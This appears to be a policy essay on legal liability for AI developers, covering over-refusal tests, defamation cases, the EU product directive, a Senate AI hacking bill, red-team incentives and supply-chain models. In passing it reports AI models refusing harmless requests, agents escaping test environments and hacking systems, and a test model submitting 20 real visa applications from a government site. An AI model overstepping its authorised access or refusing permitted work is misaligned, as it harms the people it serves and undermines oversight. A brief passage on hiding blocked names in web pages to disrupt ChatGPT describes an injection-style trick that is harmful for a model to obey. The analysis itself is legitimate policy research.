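In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tyler Tone (2026) of FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, expects broad liability to lead AI developers to block whole subjects. He observes that newspaper editors can read every sentence before printing it, while an AI developer has to rely on blunter tools. He compares chatbots to a mushroom guide that identified a poisonous species as safe. Two readers who trusted the guide needed liver transplants, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the publisher was not liable, because the fear of lawsuits could stop people from writing about anything practical.

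The comparison is useful for general information, but it also shows a drawback of protection from liability, since the two readers recovered nothing from the publisher. A chatbot developer can also do more than a publisher to find and fix mistakes after release, because it can test the model repeatedly and correct it for everyone at once.

Some proposed laws would give companies an especially strong reason to block a topic. Keckley (2026), in *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators*, describes a New York bill that would impose liability when chatbots give advice that only licensed professionals, such as lawyers, may give. If even a correct legal answer counted as unlicensed advice, a company could protect itself by refusing to answer but not by making its answers more accurate.

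### Blocked names, disclaimers and a withdrawn model

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found several other names with the same effect, some belonging to people who had complained about false accusations. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery case in which he was actually the whistleblower. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment claim against him.

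A name filter is among the easiest safeguards to add, but it also blocks accurate answers about the person and everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica pointed out that someone could hide a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

The filters fit the theory well, but that doesn't prove lawsuits caused them. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it restored the name. It didn't fully explain the others. European law gives people rights over inaccurate personal data, which could explain some of them. The list also included Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor with no publicly known dispute with the company. OpenAI blocked only a handful of names and kept answering questions about everyone else, which is a much smaller reaction than the worked example predicts.

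Companies occasionally withdraw a model instead. In fall 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, and said it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma in their own software. Because the complaint came from a senator rather than a court, political pressure may have mattered more than expected damages.

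*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host's suit that OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds, was an important test of disclaimers. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages he pasted in. When he supplied only a link, it first replied that it couldn't open the page, but later produced an invented summary in which Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published it.

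Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. Cason relied on ChatGPT's warning about the link, OpenAI's general notices that the chatbot could be wrong, and Riehl's own disbelief. Second, Walters hadn't shown negligence, let alone actual malice. He argued that a careful company wouldn't release a system that makes up accusations, but she thought that standard would amount to strict liability. She also gave OpenAI credit for its work to reduce errors and warn users about them. Third, Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

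The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI both on how a reader would understand the answer and on whether the company had been careful. But they were not enough by themselves to decide the case. Riehl had received a specific warning minutes earlier, had the real complaint at hand and didn't believe what he read. OpenAI would have a much harder case if an employer asked about a job applicant and quietly rejected her. Eugene Volokh had argued in 2023 that a general warning about errors shouldn't protect an AI company, since a newspaper can't avoid liability by labeling an accusation as a rumor. Other courts can agree with him, because a trial court's decision doesn't bind them.

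### Tests of over-refusal

If legal pressure made chatbots much too cautious, we would expect them to refuse many harmless requests. Researchers test this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 such questions. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright when it ran with Meta's original safety instructions.

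OR-Bench, a much larger test that Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, covered 32 models. Models that rejected more dangerous requests generally also rejected more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Preventing bad answers by refusing more often therefore seems to deprive users of some good ones.

The most relevant results for defamation come from August 2025, when OpenAI tested Anthropic's models on factual questions, including questions about people. The models couldn't search the web. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Both companies operated under the same American law, so the difference must come largely from how they trained their models. Many of the refusals were sensible, because a model shouldn't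 guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Refusals of ordinary requests have become rare. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 each refused less than half a percent of the harmless requests in its tests. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest over-refusal rate of any recent Claude model. The requests in Anthropic's tests were easier than those in XSTest, so the percentages aren't comparable with Llama 2's.

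Over-refusal has causes other than law. Training on human feedback can teach a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants. Companies also worry about embarrassing headlines and helping someone build a weapon. Llama 2 was already refusing harmless questions in 2023, when hardly anyone had sued an AI developer over a chatbot's advice. By August 2026, one tracker cited by Tone counted nearly 100 liability cases, yet the leading models had become less likely to refuse harmless requests.

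This is evidence against the strongest predictions of a chilling effect. Refusals might still have fallen further without the lawsuits, since better training has helped models tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. The general tests also contain few questions about named individuals or personal medical problems, where legal exposure is greatest. A fairer test would compare how often a model refuses the same question before and after a lawsuit on that subject, or in places with different liability rules.

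### Medical implants and manufacturing research

Older industries provide better evidence on whether liability drives products off the market. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after patients sued over faulty jaw implants in the United States. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants and earned only a few cents from each one. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants then alarmed other suppliers, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

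Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' patenting of new materials didn't change significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions, and the study doesn't show how many patients the missing implants would have helped or harmed. But it is good evidence that a company may leave a market when its potential liability is large compared with what it earns there.

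The same reason is unlikely to make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT, because the product brings in most of its revenue. OpenAI could more easily follow DuPont's example on a single topic, by having ChatGPT stop answering questions about it. Questions about obscure private citizens probably earn an AI company very little, and one false answer could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

More moderate liability can have the opposite effect. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s and used liability insurance costs to measure their expected liability. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products, but at very high levels they did less of both. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative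 to sales by 15%.

The increase was mainly in product research, with less effect on research into manufacturing processes. That makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims about defective designs. But Viscusi and Moore had no sudden change in the law to study, and companies with dangerous products might do more research regardless of liability. Their study also measured research and new products, not injuries.

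Another study by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that limits on the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer patents for medical devices. A likely explanation is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment. If so, broad liability for businesses that use AI could increase demand for reliable models, and immunity could reduce it.

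### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union is about to apply strict product liability to software. Constantin reports that standalone software will count as a product from 9 December 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after that date and expressly includes AI systems.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, who it is for, its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. The injured person doesn't have to design a safer alternative, although pointing to one could help.

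A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume a defect. The court may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. These rules could matter a great deal for AI models, since claimants can't see how the developer trained and tested the model.

The company can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defense is unavailable if the defect came from software or updates under the company's control, or from a missing safety update. The company can also show that complying with the law caused the defect. Finally, it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although individual countries may exclude this defense. A developer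 could hardly use this last defense for invented facts, because they are a well-known fault of language models. The defense would be more likely to work for an unexpected ability that no available test could have revealed.

The directive should make disclaimers less attractive than they were in *Walters*. Companies can't exclude their liability to injured people by contract, and the directive's introductory notes say that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Refusing to answer still protects the company, as in the United States, because the directive gives users no claim for an answer they didn't get.

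But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. A false accusation alone doesn't qualify, so national defamation law will continue to govern cases like the Munich publishers' dispute with Google. The introductory notes also say that information is not a product. Developers may therefore argue, much as Tone does about American law, that a harmful answer is information and not a defect in their software. Courts will have to decide how far that argument applies to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

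In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harms that the first leaves out. It kept the requirement of fault but would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Someone who suffers discrimination by an AI system in Europe still has to rely on national rules on evidence and fault, along with existing discrimination law. As a result, developers face more uniform pressure to prevent physical injuries than unfair decisions.

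### A Senate proposal for AI hacking

US senators have proposed going beyond damages. On September 29, 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by October 1.

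*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the bill's liability tests in more detail. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The developer standard sounds closer to negligence than to Hawley's phrase "reckless design", and it would be unusually low for a crime. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

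The senators are responding to a real gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He thought consumer-protection law and state tort law could already support civil cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found that existing law may offer no clear answer. Even Tone, who opposes broad liability for what chatbots write, says that a break-in by an AI agent is the kind of tangible harm tort law was designed for.

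Criminal penalties would affect companies differently from damages because an executive's prison sentence can't be covered by insurance or treated as an ordinary business cost. The threat of prison could influence managers who aren't worried about a payment of a few million dollars. It could also make them far too cautious if they don't know which measures a court would consider reasonable.

The developer's test depends heavily on those measures. A company could isolate its models during security tests, limit the passwords they can use and monitor what they do. It could also refuse all requests to look for flaws in software. A hospital's security staff and a criminal may ask for help with the same code, so refusing them all would stop some attacks but leave some hospitals with undiscovered flaws. The developer could go to prison for helping the criminal but would face no penalty for refusing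 to help the hospital.

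## When testing or correcting a model adds to legal risk

The Senate hacking bill would apply to a developer that knew or should have known its agent could hack. If the law covered only developers that knew, a developer could reduce its legal risk by not testing its agent. Many existing claims do depend on what a company knew, and Henderson and colleagues worry that the law could reward AI companies for avoiding knowledge of their models' risks. A company that corrects its model may also weaken its claim to immunity.

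### When a correction makes the company an author

Henderson and colleagues think that paying contractors for human feedback makes a company look more like a business that creates speech for its own platform, and such businesses typically get no immunity under Section 230. Ratings that users give without the company's direction carry less legal risk because they come from outsiders.

They are less safe from an engineering standpoint. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, who quickly manipulated it into posting racist messages.

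The legal risk of using contractors matters only to a company that would otherwise have immunity. The developer of a chatbot that writes its own answers already has a weak claim to immunity, so it loses little by hiring contractors. The risk is more serious for an operator whose search tool mostly quotes web pages and who trains it to leave out the dangerous ones. Even then, the operator can reasonably argue that contractors who taught the tool to drop unsupported accusations hardly contributed to an accusation it failed to drop.

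Human feedback can also connect a company to a crime. Liability for helping someone commit a crime usually requires more than carelessness. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for an ISIS attack when the group had only used their ordinary features. Henderson and colleagues describe a company that tells its annotators to make the model helpful whatever the user asks, with no exception for crimes, and an annotator who then improves the model's answers to criminals. Records of that work would be unusually strong evidence against the company, though Henderson and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. The company can avoid the problem by telling annotators to reject those requests, so the legal risk creates a good incentive here.

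### One fault, from the red team to the courtroom

A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Suppose one asks an unreleased chatbot about 1,000 real people with common names. For 40 of them, the chatbot invents a criminal conviction, usually because it confuses two people. The team proposes checking every accusation against court records, but that would delay the release. Instead, contractors write sample answers in which the chatbot says it can't tell which person the user means. In a second test, the chatbot still invents convictions for ten of the 40, and the company releases it.

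Months later, a landlord asks the chatbot about a woman who wants to rent an apartment. Its answer includes a made-up fraud conviction, so the landlord turns her down, and she sues.

| Document | What it helps her prove | What it helps the company prove |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | The company knew its chatbot invented convictions | It looked for the fault before release |
| Proposal to check court records | A safer design was available | It considered the design and had a reason to wait |
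| Contractors' sample answers | The company shaped what the chatbot said about people | It trained the chatbot to admit uncertainty |
| Second test | The company knew the fix was partial | The fix removed three quarters of the errors |

The second test is far more damaging if her name is among the ten, because it then shows that the company knew about a false accusation against her specifically. A public figure would probably have to prove that kind of knowledge. If her name isn't there, the test shows only that the company knew its chatbot sometimes made such mistakes. The company therefore has a legal reason to keep the total and throw away the names, even though its engineers need the names to fix the fault.

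She would get these documents through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. The federal rules let her request anything relevant that isn't privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations.

Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither would normally protect a routine red-team report, and copying a lawyer on the email wouldn't change that. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers supervise an outside security firm's investigation. A court still made the bank hand over the firm's report, because the bank would have commissioned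 a similar one anyway.

Deleting the records could be worse than keeping them. A company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects to be sued. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company.

### Which claims reward ignorance

Whether the red team made the company worse off depends on what victims have to prove. Suppose the chatbot would harm 40 people if the company never tested it, and 10 if the company tested and partly fixed it. The chances of success below are invented.

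| What a victim must prove | Successful claims without testing | Successful claims after testing and the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The company knew of this false statement | 2% of 40 = 0.8 | 20% of 10 = 2 |
| The company was careless | 50% of 40 = 20 | 20% of 10 = 2 |
| The chatbot caused the harm (strict liability) | 100% of 40 = 40 | 100% of 10 = 10 |

Testing reduces the number of successful claims only if it cuts the number of victims by a larger factor than it raises each victim's chance of winning. In the first row, testing cuts the number of victims to a quarter but makes each one ten times as likely to win, so the company is better off not testing. This can happen in defamation suits by public figures and in claims that a company helped with a crime.

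Negligence law instead encourages testing. A jury asks what a reasonable developer would have done, and red teaming is now so common that a developer who skipped it would have to explain why. In *Walters*, the judge counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors in its favor. Under strict liability, ignorance doesn't help a company, because it pays for the harm whatever it knew. Ignorance can help somewhat against a design-defect claim. A safer design may have been feasible whether or not the company looked for it, but an internal proposal for one makes that much easier to prove.

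Punitive damages complicate this, because they can depend on what a company knew even when the basic claim doesn't. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system, and the company had sold the car without inexpensive improvements. The jury awarded $125 million, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford's mistake was leaving a fault it had found, so a company that expects to fix what it finds has much less reason to fear testing. A company that can't afford the fix may prefer not to run the test.

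Juries may also punish a company for weighing the risk carefully. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 mock jurors cases about a dangerous car design. Analyzing the costs and benefits of a safer design didn't protect the company, and jurors tended to award more when the company's analysis put a higher value on human life. A developer that wrote down why it postponed the court-records check could face the same reaction, even if the decision was sensible.

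### Deliberate ignorance

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat a defendant who avoided the truth on purpose almost as if it knew. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that the doctrine applies only if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant in that case had copied a deep fryer bought in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

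A developer could do something similar by ordering a red-team exercise that leaves out questions about real people. Canceling the exercise after the first bad results would look even worse. But willful blindness doesn't cover a company that never thought of the test, because the Supreme Court requires more than recklessness or negligence.

It also matters which fact the company avoided learning. In copyright cases against video sites, courts have required knowledge of specific infringements, not just a general awareness of piracy, although *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) allowed willful blindness to count as that knowledge. Courts haven't settled whether to treat AI the same way. If they do, a developer could admit that its model often invents accusations and deny knowing about any particular one. Henderson and colleagues point out that treating general awareness as enough would weaken the incentive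 to stay ignorant, because every developer already knows that models say false things.

A victim can partly close the gap by complaining. In *Collins v. Waters* (2023), a candidate for Congress showed his opponent an official document contradicting her claim that he had been dishonorably discharged. She kept repeating the claim without checking the document, and a California appeals court held that this could support a finding of willful blindness. Robby Starbuck's letters to Google could support a similar finding against the company. But complaining helps only people who discover what a chatbot has said about them, and the woman in the example might never have learned why she lost the apartment.

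### Repairs after an injury

Suppose the company adds the court-records check after the woman sues. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops her from using that repair to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to fix a product while being sued over it. She could still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that the check was feasible if the company denied that it was.

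The protection has gaps that matter for AI. It covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury, so the contractors' earlier fix isn't protected. It also doesn't necessarily cover the investigation behind a repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test the manufacturer ran after a crash, because a test by itself doesn't make anything safer. A jury could therefore see the evaluation that led an AI company to add a safeguard, even if the safeguard itself is kept out of evidence.

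State rules can be even narrower. California doesn't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep a repair from being used as evidence. The coordinated ChatGPT suits are in California's state courts, so the plaintiffs may be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence in their strict liability claims. OpenAI's behavior has so far fit the court's reasoning, since it released parental controls about a month after the Raines sued.

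### How companies have responded

Direct evidence shows that legal risk affects how technology companies keep records. For years, Google set many employees' internal chats to disappear after 24 hours and left employees to decide which to save, even while it was facing lawsuits. In Epic Games's antitrust case against Google, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that the company had failed to preserve evidence, and he later allowed the jury to assume the missing chats were unfavorable to Google.

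Current and former Meta employees told Congress in 2025 that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on safety and well-being since 2022. That October, a judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta couldn't use privilege to keep the advice secret.

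Cybersecurity offers a broader comparison. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. Lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, so that plaintiffs couldn't obtain this information. As a result, the people who had to secure the network sometimes never received a written account of what had gone wrong.

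None of these examples involves red teaming a language model, where a developer may need the results to make the product work. AI companies' behavior is mixed. OpenAI published its chatbot's failure rates in conversations about suicide two months after the Raines sued. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported one of its own test models to the government. A practice copy of a visa form had failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications.

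According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out. The article doesn't explain the delays. The companies may have been following legal advice, but they may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment or to understand the incidents before announcing them.

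### Protecting good-faith correction

Henderson and colleagues look for a remedy in Section 230(c)(2), the provision on good-faith removal. Unlike the main immunity, it applies even if the service created the material. They would read it to mean that trying to remove falsehoods shouldn't make a company liable for its model's design if it wouldn't otherwise be. The provision's list of material that a service may remove ends with "otherwise objectionable", which they think is broad enough to include defamation. Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh (2021) read those words more narrowly, as covering only the kinds of speech that Congress had traditionally regulated in electronic media.

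The proposal fits the statute's purpose better than its wording. The provision protects a company from liability "on account of" removing material, but a defamed person sues over what the company failed to remove. The provision also isn't a rule of evidence, so it might not stop a plaintiff from using the second test to show what the company knew. Henderson and colleagues themselves doubt that it would cover a model trained on messages the company wrote. It would help most in the narrow case of a retrieval tool whose operator filters out bad sources.

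Henderson and colleagues also propose a more direct solution, in which courts would stop asking about the company's state of mind when its AI system defames someone. They don't want strict liability instead, because they think it could shut down a promising industry. If courts asked only whether the company had designed and tested its system reasonably, the red-team report would count mostly in the company's favor. But the Supreme Court has based the actual-malice rule on the First Amendment, so a legislature couldn't simply repeal it for public figures. Henderson and colleagues think the constitutional reasons for the rule are weaker when the speaker is a machine, but a court would have to agree before a legislature could drop it.

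### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers can find faults that a company would rather not look for. Their reports are useful to the public, but they can make the company harder to defend in court, because it can no longer say it didn't know about the faults. A company can discourage this research through its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

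Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Henderson, proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps with independent reviewers deciding who qualifies. The second promise may matter more, because a company can close an account much faster than it can file a lawsuit. Midjourney had banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce images closely resembling film stills.

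These promises would bind only the companies that made them. A prosecutor could still bring charges under the hacking law, and a company could define good faith narrowly enough to exclude its critics. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't have solved the problem.

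### Incident reports and the White House proposal

Until recently, American policy on AI incidents relied more on threats than on protection. In September 2026 the administration's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

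A month later, the task force changed its approach. At a closed meeting on November 12, its officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, as Eastland reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). A Chinese-language account, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), attributes the details to an unnamed official. The task force reportedly thought the usual standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and deter companies from sharing important information. It urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

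The text of the recommendation doesn't appear to be public, and the administration's public statement has a different emphasis. According to The Express Tribune, the statement discussed helping providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". For AI developers, it mentioned only progress on national standards for reporting incidents and sharing information. So it is unclear what an AI company would have to report, or whether protection would cover the carelessness that caused the incident.

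Even a generous version would leave much of the legal risk in place. Agencies can limit the penalties they seek, but they can't stop a hacked company from suing the developer, and the report might help that company's case. A 12-month limit is also short compared with most investigations, so a developer that reported in the eleventh month would need to know whether its protection would last.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more precise. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about digital threats in the approved way, but doesn't excuse them for the security failures that let an attacker in. The Act was due to expire in December 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that losing the Act's protections could change how companies weigh the risks of disclosing vulnerabilities.

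Aviation has the best-known system for confidential reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a national reporting program and soon asked NASA to run it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licenses.

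NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who made an unintentional mistake and reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

This approach would be harder to apply to AI incidents. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, and nobody could disguise which company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The White House also wants reports of serious incidents, which the aviation program leaves to accident investigators. An agency could still usefully copy the program's exclusions. It could reduce penalties for a developer that promptly reported an agent's unexpected behavior, but not for one that had ignored its own red team.

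Another aviation rule deals more directly with private lawsuits. Federal law prevents plaintiffs in a damages case from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on an accident, although they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would let a developer give the government a frank analysis that plaintiffs couldn't use against it in a damages case. But it wouldn't cover the tests a company ran before anything went wrong. The woman who lost the apartment could still demand the list of ten names, so a company that feared such a list would still have a reason not to make one.

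## Which company in the supply chain is liable

The woman who lost the apartment had one company to sue, because the same company trained the chatbot and offered it to the public. But her landlord might have used a tenant-screening service that a small software firm had built on another company's model. If that service had falsely reported that she had a fraud conviction, the model's developer, the software firm that deployed it and the landlord could each have prevented the harm. The developer could have trained the model to flag cases where it can't tell two people apart. The deployer could have checked convictions against court records, and the landlord could have asked her about the conviction.

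Holding one party liable changes how the others behave. In the study of small aircraft, accidents fell once owners could no longer expect money from the manufacturer. Similar shifts can happen between a developer and a deployer, but they are harder to predict because the deployer is also the developer's customer. The earlier model can't show these shifts because it covers only a single company choosing its safety budget. Two recent papers model the supply chain and reach different conclusions about whether a modest safety rule for deployers could do harm.

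### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
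3. The developer decides how safe to make the model and pays for that work.
4. The specialist can make the model safer still, at its own expense, before selling the product. It can also walk away, and then neither company earns anything.

The paper assumes that a safer product brings in more revenue. With the numbers in its main example and an equal split of the revenue, the two profits are

developer: s/2 − d²

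specialist: s/2 − (s − d)²

where d is the safety of the model when the developer hands it over and s is the safety of the final product. Because the costs are squared, each improvement costs more than the one before.

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the developer has reached. Beyond that point, its half of the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

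Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the specialist has to do all the work. That costs the specialist about 0.240, but its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The developer also collects 0.245, more than before, and final safety falls to 0.49.

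Before the rule, a developer that did nothing would have ended up with a product at only 0.25 and lost much of its revenue. The rule removes that risk by forcing the specialist to make up the difference.

A drop of 0.01 hardly matters, but a weaker minimum can do more damage. The table applies the paper's formulas to several minimums, with the revenue still split equally.

| Minimum for the specialist | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety |
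|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A minimum of 0.30 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. At 0.38, the developer finds it barely worthwhile to stop contributing, and the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, although the specialist still does most of the safety work.

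In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the companies renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the rule. The developer then contributes 0.245, almost as much as before, but takes about 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit. Final safety is again 0.49. So the rule can hurt the specialist through the contract even when it barely changes the developer's contribution.

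Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful minimums widens as the developer's share grows. The effect also appears in their simulations of companies that choose a product's performance as well as its safety.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies wouldn't reach these levels voluntarily, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would earn more by going back to adding only 0.25. The rule lets each company rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

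This model doesn't include lawsuits, but a negligence rule that applied only to deployers would create a similar minimum if damages were high enough that no deployer would risk falling below the standard. The main reason to doubt the result is that the specialist can't switch to another developer. A real deployer left with almost no profit might switch to a competing developer's safer AI model, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to keep contributing.

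### One developer and several competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

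A firm's cost of producing one unit with the model's help is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the number of safety-training examples the developer uses, and k is the number the firm adds. The exponent ρ is less than one because the developer's examples suit the firm's business less well than its own. If ρ were 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples would be worth 100 of the firm's. The first term, a, covers ordinary production and any accidents that would happen even with perfect training. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β determines how quickly that cost falls as training increases. If β were 0.5, a firm would need four times as much training to halve it.

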